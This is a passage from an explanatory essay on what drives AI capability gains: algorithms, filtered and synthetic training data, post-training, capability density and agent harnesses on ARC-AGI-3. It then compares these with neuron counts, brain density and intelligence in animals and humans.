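Finding better algorithms also takes resources. For a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at AI companies, counting both staff and experiments, has been tripling every year, and they use a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. If these figures are right, algorithms improved quickly only because research effort was growing just as fast.

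In the simplest version of the model that fits these figures, a fixed research effort adds the same amount to algorithmic efficiency each year. After ten years, efficiency would be about 12 times its starting level, compared with 59,000 times if it had kept tripling every year. Other versions that fit equally well give different totals, but in all of them the percentage gain shrinks each year.

A company with a fixed number of chips could still hire more researchers, but whether this would help depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If researchers can reason their way past many of the tests, progress could continue on the same hardware. But if they have to wait for chips to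 test each new idea, hiring more of them will mostly make the queue longer.

The direct evidence doesn't settle how easily companies can substitute researchers for experimental compute. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this using changes in the relative price of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

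Methods whose benefits depend on scale make the problem harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a future improvement might help only large models and even reduce the performance of small ones. Researchers who tested it only on small models might discard it.

AI systems can do some of the research, so better models may find better algorithms, which then produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this effect must be for progress to speed up with no growth in compute or human staff. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach as Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. For progress to keep accelerating, those 6.5 points must make research at least 2.7 times as productive, which is about 15% per point.

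Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises research productivity by 9%. They base this on a survey in which engineers at Anthropic said its Claude models made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. At 9% per point, a gain of 6.5 points makes research only about 1.75 times as productive, so progress without additional compute or staff would continue but gradually slow. This estimate is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers are very likely overestimates. They also think the effect has been growing, so an average over this period may not hold for later models.

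A test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggests that the effect might stay limited because paying for more AI labour isn't enough once the easy ideas have run out. METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors, whose work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run on a single problem, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

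The 15% threshold also assumes that capability follows the first formula, *A* × *T*. Under the second formula, once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms no longer make the models better at research. The acceleration would then stop until someone added more compute.

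## What do better data, later training and better use of a model add?

Epoch AI suspects that better training text accounts for much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress. If so, changing only the text should produce large gains. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a contest in which only the text varies. They released 240 trillion tokens of raw web text and fixed the model's design and size, the training program and the number of training tokens. Contestants choose which documents to include, and 53 tests measure the resulting model's performance.

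### Better text at the same compute

The researchers' own best entry used a simple filter. They removed spam and duplicates, then trained a small program to tell random web pages from text that explains things, such as answers to instructions and popular posts in a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They kept the 10% of documents that looked most like explanations. The finished collection, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the raw text.

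They compared it with FineWeb-Edu, another filtered collection, by training models with seven billion parameters on each. Random guessing gives a core score of 0 out of 100 and about 25% on the MMLU exam.

| Training text | Tokens read | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3% |
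| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8% |

At equal compute, the better text raised the exam score by up to 13.5 points. With half the tokens, and so half the compute, DCLM-Baseline also did slightly better than FineWeb-Edu. A longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens, with code and mathematics added, reached 63.7%. Meta's Llama 3 8B reached 66.2%, but with 6.6 times as much compute.

It is hard to tell in advance which text will improve a model. Keeping the pages that other sites link to most made models worse than skipping that step. In one comparison, a model trained on text selected for its resemblance to Wikipedia scored 35.7 on the core tests, against 41.0 with the filter that selected explanations. Human judgements of quality also helped little. Many of the tests consist of questions, so selecting explanations may partly fit the text to the tests. Leakage of test questions into the training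 text seems a smaller worry, because deleting the MMLU questions that the researchers found there did not lower the score.

Newer work confirms the basic result. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compares Gemma 3 models of several sizes trained on 172 billion tokens of either filtered or randomly sampled web text. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tests.

The advantage may not last as training runs grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) varies model size and training length, and finds that unfiltered text goes from the worst choice to the best as compute increases. This is probably because a small run can't use all the available text anyway, so it loses nothing by leaving out the poor text. A run of 15 trillion tokens would have to go through DCLM-Baseline about four times, and by then some new text of lower quality may help the model more than further repetition.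 *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) likewise concludes that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that small, excellent collections lack variety.

The advantage of a strict data filter seems to shrink as compute grows, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew. Results from small training runs may therefore exaggerate how much filtering helps the largest developers.

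### Counting the teacher's compute

Some filters also rely on a larger model to label their training examples. The filter in *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) learned from 500,000 examples labelled by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other developers have a model rewrite the training text, for instance as clear explanations or summaries, and then train a new model on the result.

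Suppose a teacher model with 70 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a student model with seven billion. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the tokens takes 1.4 × 10^23 operations, not counting those spent processing the original texts. Training the student on the tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations, at six per parameter per token. If the teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its own training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 150 times as many as the student's. The student might look very efficient if its developer reports only the compute used to train it, which is less than 1% of the total.

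Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether a small model's training compute should include that of its teacher. The answer seems to depend on the purpose of the count. A developer planning the next model can leave out the compute already used to train an existing teacher and count only the compute needed to run it. Anyone who claims that capability can grow without more computing power has to include the teacher's training compute, though thousands of students may share that teacher.

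A strong teacher may not be necessary for rewriting. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports better results from a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters than from an earlier method with a 70-billion-parameter rewriter, at up to a thirtieth of the cost. In the example above, the small rewriter would use about 8% as much compute as the student's training. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a company's paper on its own synthetic text, also found that the quality of the rewriting model did not predict the quality of the text. The two papers' results conflict on other points, though. Neither of the two BeyondWeb prompts tested in the 2026 paper produced text as good as DCLM-Baseline.

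This makes sense if the rewriter mostly rearranges information already in the original. A student that learns skills from a teacher's worked solutions presumably depends much more on how good the teacher is.

### Unlimited compute, fixed text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples. If that continues, developers will have far more compute than fresh text to use it on.

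The researchers trained every model on the same 200 million tokens to see what the extra compute could still do. With the usual method, repeating the text or enlarging the model helped only up to a point. Beyond that, the loss on unfamiliar text rose, probably because the models were memorising their training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

A stronger setting for weight decay, which pulls every parameter a little towards zero at each step, largely prevented this. The largest models needed about 30 times the standard amount. With that change, larger models kept improving, and the loss followed

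$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The second term shrinks almost to nothing as *N* grows, but the 3.43 stays. Training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions lowered the limit further.

| Method on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Text the usual method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, best settings | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
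| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best system the researchers built, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as training on 3.75 times as much text would. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) supports the shape of the curve for groups of models, in which the loss above the limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of models. Five models would then achieve 80% of the gain from going from one model to an unlimited number, and ten would achieve 90%.

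So unlimited compute lowered the loss only as much as having about five times as much text would. That is a useful gain, since the web would take 56 years to grow by the same factor at 3% a year. But the researchers estimate that even unlimited text would leave a loss of about 1.9. If so, unlimited compute removes only about a third of the loss that more text could remove. They expect the factor of five to hold for larger collections, although they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

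The researchers had eight models with 300 million parameters each write new text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the group's advantage. More surprisingly, a single 300-million-parameter model could teach a new model of the same design to outperform it. Because the teacher was no larger than the student, the only extra resource to count is the compute used to write the text and train twice.

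On Chollet's definition, these models became more intelligent, because they gained more skill from the same evidence. But they still need far more data than a child does to learn language. A child who hears 20,000 words a day would hear 73 million by age ten. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many. If the child heard five times as many words, Llama 3's total would still be about 40,000 times as large.

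The ratio does not measure how much better the child learns, because children also see, touch and experiment, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution, which Chollet would count among their priors. Llama 3 also learned about far more subjects than any ten-year-old knows. Still, a fivefold gain from unlimited compute closes little of such a gap, so a method that learned as efficiently as a child would have to differ in more than the amount of compute.

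### Why GPT-5 needed less training than GPT-4.5

Developers can also improve a model after it has learned to predict text, a stage called post-training. This used to consist mostly of teaching the model to follow instructions. In the newer form, the model works through problems step by step, software checks the answers where it can, and training makes successful reasoning more likely.

Epoch AI thinks new post-training methods let OpenAI make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding, with what was very likely less training compute. Before reasoning methods arrived around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, $20 million of pretraining followed by $2 million of post-training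 matches the older approach with $200 million of pretraining. This estimate is based on limited data, and the reduction varies from test to test.

GPT-4.5 was not necessarily a failure of pretraining. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, estimated a trend from eight Llama 3 models released within eight months and extended it to GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted, or better. Yet according to Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Both accounts can be right if additional pretraining compute still improved models as much as usual, but the same compute improved them much more when used for post-training.

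OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the new post-training too. Epoch AI suggests that this would have taken more experiments, a larger set of suitable problems and more time than the company had, given the pressure from competition to release something.

The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. A reasoning model also writes longer answers, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

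The saving is also unlikely to be repeated. When post-training is 1% of total training compute, tripling it adds almost nothing to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would make it as large as pretraining compute within eight months. After that, increasing it further would add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

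Even so, for a while the size of a training run was a poor predictor of which model was best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, a rate that implies a 56-fold increase over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the larger models but did not clearly beat its competitors' best.

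### Capability per parameter

Small models have improved quickly as well. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, express this as a model's "capability density":

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}(S)}{N}$$

*N* is the model's number of parameters, and *S* is its test score. *N̂*(*S*) is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

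The reference models were too small to score above chance on most tests, so the researchers estimated *N̂* in two steps, much as Marin did for its forecasts. They used one curve to relate a model's size to its loss on the correct answers, assuming it was trained on a trillion tokens, and an S-shaped curve to relate that loss to test scores. They then used both curves in reverse to convert a score into a number of parameters.

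Among 29 open models, the highest density so far doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh each year. Cheaper computing adds little to this trend, shortening the doubling time only from about 100 days to 88 when Xiao and colleagues combined the two.

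Capability density is almost unrelated to information density. A parameter in a newer model does not hold many more bits than one in an older model, and both models use the same memory chips. If the measurements are even roughly right, capability on these tests can grow many times over with no growth in information density.

The density figures are less informative about compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 86 billion on 1.4 trillion. The small model's high density may be warranted, but the model did not need less training compute than the larger one.

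The five well-known tests used in the original study are another weak point. Some developers train on similar questions, deliberately or not, which raises the scores without making the models more capable elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge this, and that using different tests or reference models changes the rate. Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, whose MiniCPM models are both the reference series and among the densest in the results. The law also tracks the highest density reached so far, which tends to be higher the more models there are. MIRI's catch-up estimates have the same bias.

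Bojie Li also tested the densing law with his questions about obscure facts. If the law held for these questions, the scores of models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The law therefore does not seem to apply to the recall of unrelated facts.

The densest model is not necessarily the most capable. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models of its time, but several much smaller ones had a higher density. Shrinking a good model did not reliably increase its density either, as only one of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues tested was denser than its original.

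### One model, two scores

All these examples involved training a different model, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a large difference between two ways of running the same model. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out the goal and how the game works by experiment. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize published its results in September 2026, Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

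A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives Astra everything needed to solve the game, but Astra has to select what to record in its notes for later moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to carry the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise the history when it becomes too long.

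The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so it is fairer to compare them row by row.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
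| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Extra inference compute is very unlikely to explain the higher scores, because the adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. At maximum effort, the score rose by 36 points while the cost fell by a third. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Prices and token counts are only proxies for operations, and the token comparison leaves out games that Astra solved with only one harness, but all the available measures of resource use were lower with the adapter.

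OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. In July the company studied an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in what was then the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again before the next action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same pattern.

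The harness explains only part of the gap between Astra and Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the newer model was much better even without the additional memory. Sol's 38.3% with memory also suggests that good memory is not enough by itself, though that score comes from the public games, which are a different set.

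It is debatable which of the two scores measures Astra's intelligence. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models and thinks a future general intelligence should manage with it. But human players remember their reasoning between moves, and they would probably do badly too if they forgot it after every action. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Needing few actions is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, since each action is a piece of experience. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most problems outside them.

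The dispute matters less for the necessity reading. With the same parameters and training compute, and very probably less inference compute, the same model solved far more unfamiliar games. A model with little training might not be able to do the same, because OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning. The adapter let Astra use abilities that a great deal of earlier compute had helped to produce.

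## Do animals with more or denser neurons think better?

An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human brain and has about three times as many neurons, so its overall neuron density is about the same as ours. Nobody has found any sign that elephants are far more intelligent than people, as they should be if brain size or the total number of neurons determined how well an animal thinks.

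Animal brains are a useful check on the evidence from computers because they evolved without being designed around a theory of intelligence. Species also combine brain size, neuron number, packing density and wiring in different ways. But comparisons between species are much harder to control than experiments with language models. These four properties often change together, and crows and apes, for example, also differ in eyesight, diet and patience.

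### How to count billions of cells

Many recent neuron counts come from a method called the isotropic fractionator. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used it in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They cut the brain into blocks and ground each block in detergent, which left a liquid full of loose cell nuclei. They then dyed the nuclei and counted them in small samples under a microscope. If a sample of a ten-thousandth of a millilitre contains 200 nuclei, and the block produced 50 millilitres of liquid, the block had 100 million nuclei, one for each cell. A second marker sticks only to the nuclei of neurons. If it marks 5% of all the nuclei, the block had five million neurons.

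*The uniqueness of the human brain* gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the human brain. About 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that researchers associate with reasoning and planning. Both numbers are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence is consistent with anything from 61 to 99 billion for the whole brain, while Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the 86 billion figure. Three studies of the cortex found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had about twice as many neurons as others.

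Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that elephants need such a large cerebellum partly to control the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle.

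| | Human | African elephant | Minke whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1.4 kg | about 3 times the human brain | 2.7 kg |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion | 57 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | at most about 6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Neurons per milligram of brain | about 61,000 | about the same as in humans | about 21,000 |

Humans rank clearly first in only one of the four rows, the number of cortical neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed the counting method with Roberto Lent, holds that the absolute number of cortical neurons is the best single guide to an animal's mental abilities, and this ranking fits her view.

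Neuron density alone is a poor guide to intelligence, even within one brain. A whale's cerebellum has about 130,000 neurons per milligram and its cortex about 1,500, so the cerebellum is about 84 times as dense. The cerebellum may well do more than control movement, but few people would say it contributes the most to a whale's intelligence.

### Do whales have more cortical neurons than people?

Until recently, whales seemed a clear exception to Herculano-Houzel's view. Studies had reported about 13 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and over 37 billion for the pilot whale, which is more than twice the human average. Those studies used stereology, in which researchers count the neurons inside small frames on thin slices of tissue and scale the result up to the whole cortex.

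Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found only 3.2 billion cortical neurons in their minke whale, a quarter of the earlier figure. They attribute the difference to too little sampling in the earlier study, which they say used 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, so each counted neuron stood for about 60 million others. But if the counting frames were representative, chance would typically put a count of 215 off by about 7%. A fourfold error would require frames in unrepresentative places or some other bias.

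The new count also has weaknesses. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted the neurons in half of one pilot whale's brain and doubled the result, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on another pilot whale. They also write that the high figures would have contradicted the hypothesis of one of their team, Herculano-Houzel. Still, their count of the other cells in the whale's cortex roughly matches the earlier study's, which makes a general fault in the method less likely. They now place whales level with macaques, baboons and elephants in number of cortical neurons, and below the great apes. Whales may therefore not be a counterexample after all, although elephants still are one for the total number of neurons.

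### Small brains with many neurons

*T. rex the Tool Maker*, a post on the palaeontologist Darren Naish's blog Tet Zoo, gives neuron counts for three animals with brains of similar mass: about 14 million for a turtle, 59 million for a mammal and 164 million for a songbird.

Olkowicz and colleagues established this pattern in 2016 by counting neurons in parrots and songbirds, which include crows. *Bird brains* reports that they found about twice as many neurons in these birds as in primates with brains of similar size, with a larger share in the forebrain. Flight may explain why the neurons are so densely packed, since every extra gram makes flying harder. Smaller neurons also shorten the distances that signals travel, which may make the brain faster.

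*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* finds that neuron density usually falls as brains grow, based on 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles. In Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues' formulas, a non-primate mammal with ten times as many neurons has a brain about 20 times as heavy, because its neurons also get larger. A primate's brain becomes only about 13 times as heavy. The same increase in brain size therefore gives a primate more neurons than it gives other mammals. Here density matters because it allows more neurons to fit into a head of a given size, much as denser chips allow more transistors to fit into one machine.

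### Tests of self-control

In a study published in 2014, MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, as *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes. In one, food appeared in the same place until the experimenter moved it while the animal watched. The animal then had to search in the new place instead of the usual one. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of bumping into the wall in front of the visible food.

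The species with the largest brains did best, and absolute brain volume predicted success better than any other measure the researchers tried. But *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, which reanalyses the data, reports a significant correlation with brain size among monkeys and apes and none among other mammals (*p* = 0.71, meaning chance alone would often produce a correlation at least as strong).

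The reanalysis also tested which groups beat chance on the moved-food task. Its statistics imply average scores of 2.2 standard deviations above chance for 14 species of monkeys and apes, 0.2 for six species of lemurs and their relatives, and 0.4 for three species of birds. The effect for monkeys and apes is very large. Three species are too few to support conclusions about birds in general.

Later experiments showed that the results depend heavily on which birds are tested. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, these three members of the crow family did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task, despite having far smaller brains. Ravens also matched great apes on a wider set of tests in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. An animal therefore doesn't need a large brain to perform at this level.

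Neuron numbers explain the crows' success better than brain size does, but not completely. Gorillas and orangutans have about eight billion cortical neurons, while crows have fewer than two billion in the corresponding part of the brain. The cylinder task may be too easy to reveal a difference between these apes and crows, since any animal that never bumps into the wall gets the highest possible score. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good results even for a small songbird.

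Parrots make the neuron explanation harder to defend. They have about as many neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, as songbirds do, packed about as densely, and they can wait a long time for a better reward. Yet they did worse than crows on the cylinder task. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether this reflects the birds' abilities or a flaw in the test. If the test is flawed, its results for the other 36 species are also less informative than they seemed.

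Wiring might explain some of the difference. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons per cerebellar neuron, compared with 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. Parrots also have an enlarged relay between the two regions that other birds lack. According to the *NSF Workshop Report*, the crow pallium consists of dense clusters of cells and lacks the overall layers of a mammal's cortex, although parts of it process information in similar columns. Brains with quite different layouts can thus support similar abilities, and a similar neuron count doesn't guarantee similar circuits.

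### Innovation in the wild

Field observations avoid some of the problems of laboratory tests. Sol and colleagues compared neuron counts with reports of wild birds eating a new food or getting food in a new way. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that species with more pallial neurons innovated more, as did species with larger brains, whether measured absolutely or relative to body size.

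Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, consider Sol and colleagues' study the only one so far to combine measured neuron counts with statistics that allow for family relationships between species. Such statistics matter because ten species of crow may all have inherited both their many neurons and their inventiveness from one ancestor, so they can't be counted as ten independent pieces of evidence. The link that Sol and colleagues found is statistically significant but not necessarily strong, and inventive feeding is only one kind of intelligence. The result supports the modest reading that more neurons tend to help.

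Body size complicates any link between neuron counts and intelligence. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, 90% among primates and 60% among birds. A larger body may need more neurons to sense and control it. Male southern elephant seals have brains averaging 1,431 grams, 59% heavier than the females' average of 899 grams. This difference probably has more to do with the males' larger bodies than with their intelligence.

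On their analysis, even humans have about the number of neurons expected for a primate of our weight. That prediction must be loose, though, because gorillas weigh more than people and have half as many cortical neurons. A strong link with body mass also doesn't show what the additional neurons do. Large animals might use some to run their bodies and the rest to think.

### Larger brains within one species

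Comparing members of the same species removes many of these differences. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and do better on some tests than those bred for smaller brains. Researchers found no such link in laboratory mice. Caspar and colleagues call the evidence equivocal, and describe a moderate effect in people that differs markedly between men and women.

Studies generally find a correlation of about 0.2 between people's brain volume and their scores on intelligence tests. This means that brain volume accounts for about 4% of the variance in scores. We would expect someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average to score three points above average on a typical IQ scale. If we picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the larger brain had the higher score, we would be right about 56% of the time.

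The other 96% includes differences in wiring, health, schooling and motivation, as well as test errors. Even the 4% may not be an effect of volume, since good childhood nutrition could increase both brain size and test scores. Volume is also only a rough proxy for the number of neurons, so we can't tell from the correlation how much adding neurons would help if everything else stayed the same.

### Was Tyrannosaurus as clever as a baboon?

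If neuron numbers predicted intelligence well, we could use them to estimate the intelligence of animals that no one can test. Herculano-Houzel (2022), in *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons*, tried this with dinosaurs. She estimated brain mass from the space inside fossil skulls, used the ratio of brain to body mass to decide whether each species followed the bird or reptile rule relating brain mass to neuron number, and then applied that rule. According to Kreier, in *How smart was T. rex?*, she classed *Tyrannosaurus rex* with the birds and estimated that it had 3.3 billion neurons in part of its forebrain, about as many as a baboon. She concluded that such dinosaurs had flexible minds and the biological capacity to make tools and develop a culture.

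In *How smart was T. rex?* (2024), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues rejected every step of Herculano-Houzel's inference. She had assumed that the brain filled nearly the whole braincase, as it does in birds. In crocodiles and their relatives it fills only 31% to 42%, and they thought the same was probably true of *Tyrannosaurus*. Assuming a smaller brain, they estimated that it had about 1.7 billion neurons under the bird rule and 360 million under the reptile rule, which they preferred.

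The choice of rule therefore affects the estimate more than the assumed brain size does. Assuming a smaller brain roughly halves the estimate, from 3.3 to 1.7 billion neurons, while switching to the reptile rule divides it by almost five. *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* repeats the calculation, accounting for the animal's place in the family tree, and gets about 378 million. But even given the reptile rule and a particular brain size, the 95% interval runs from about 100 million to 1.3 billion.

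The last step, from neurons to behaviour, is the most relevant to computers. Cristián Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, one of the critics, told Kreier that having a primate's number of neurons "does not make you a primate". University of Alberta's *T. rex about as smart as your average crocodile* (2024) adds that an animal that large needed many neurons just to control its body, and that reptile brains lack some of the circuits found in birds and mammals. Tet Zoo gives the example of giraffes, which have about 1.7 billion cortical neurons, more than crows, but show no sign of tool use or complex culture. This would be better evidence if more researchers had tested giraffes.

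Herculano-Houzel responded to the criticism by calling hers a simple study based on solid published data, as Popular Science's *T. rex was probably about as intelligent as a crocodile* reports. In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like* (2025), Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues then criticised both sides for oversimplifying. They defended forebrain neuron counts as the best available brain measure for comparing living birds and mammals, but agreed that nobody can count a dinosaur's neurons reliably. Caspar and colleagues objected in their 2025 reply that none of the 16 studies Jensen's team cited to link neuron counts to intelligence had used those counts directly. Because of the new minke whale count, they also withdrew their own argument that whales have more cortical neurons than people but are not more intelligent.

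The critics are probably right about *Tyrannosaurus*, because the inference depends on three uncertain steps and each could be off by a large factor. Neuron numbers may still matter. The critics themselves call them one factor among many, and say the link is too noisy to predict the behaviour of a single species.

### What limits the density of a brain

Even if more neurons tend to help, energy use is one reason evolution doesn't pack them as tightly as possible. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* says the human brain uses 15 to 25 watts in a volume of about 1.35 litres. With the songbird's advantage over the mammal in Tet Zoo's comparison, it would hold about 240 billion neurons in the same space. At the same power per neuron, its consumption would rise from about 20 watts to 56. A 70-kilogram person uses about 140 watts, by Chaisson's average for the human body. The extra 36 watts would raise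 that to 176, and the brain's share from 14% to about 32%. Smaller neurons may use less power, which would reduce the increase, but a person with such a brain would still have to find much more food.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which blood has to carry away. The skull already contains about 200 cubic centimetres of blood, and a denser brain would need more vessels, which would take up some of the space saved by smaller neurons. Whales may have the opposite problem, because water draws heat from the body about 90 times faster than air. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues mention a hypothesis that whales evolved large brains to keep their neurons warm, independently of any need to think better.

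Thin fibres also carry signals less reliably. A neuron sends a signal along its fibre, or axon, by opening channels that let charged atoms through, and each channel sometimes opens or closes at random. If each channel is open half the time, the number open at any moment typically varies by about 1% around its average when there are 10,000 channels, and by about 10% when there are 100. A thinner axon has fewer channels along each stretch and needs less current to set off a signal, so random openings are more likely to start a false one. Below a certain thickness, the axon would be too noisy to use.

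Thin axons also carry signals more slowly. In axons without an insulating sheath, speed grows roughly with the square root of the diameter. If every part of a brain with such axons shrank to a quarter of its length and thickness, signals would travel a quarter of the distance at half the speed, so they would arrive in half the time, not a quarter. A brain's structure is a compromise between speed, noise, energy and space, and the best compromise for a crow, which has to fly, is unlikely to suit an elephant.

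### Ten bits a second

Estimates of a brain's throughput depend on what one counts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites an estimate of 5.5 × 10^16 bits a second for signals inside the human brain. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that the senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, but that human behaviour carries only about ten.

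*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of ten bits a second counts only choices that affect the result of a task. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing, because it doesn't change the text. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for tasks involving perception, movement and memory.

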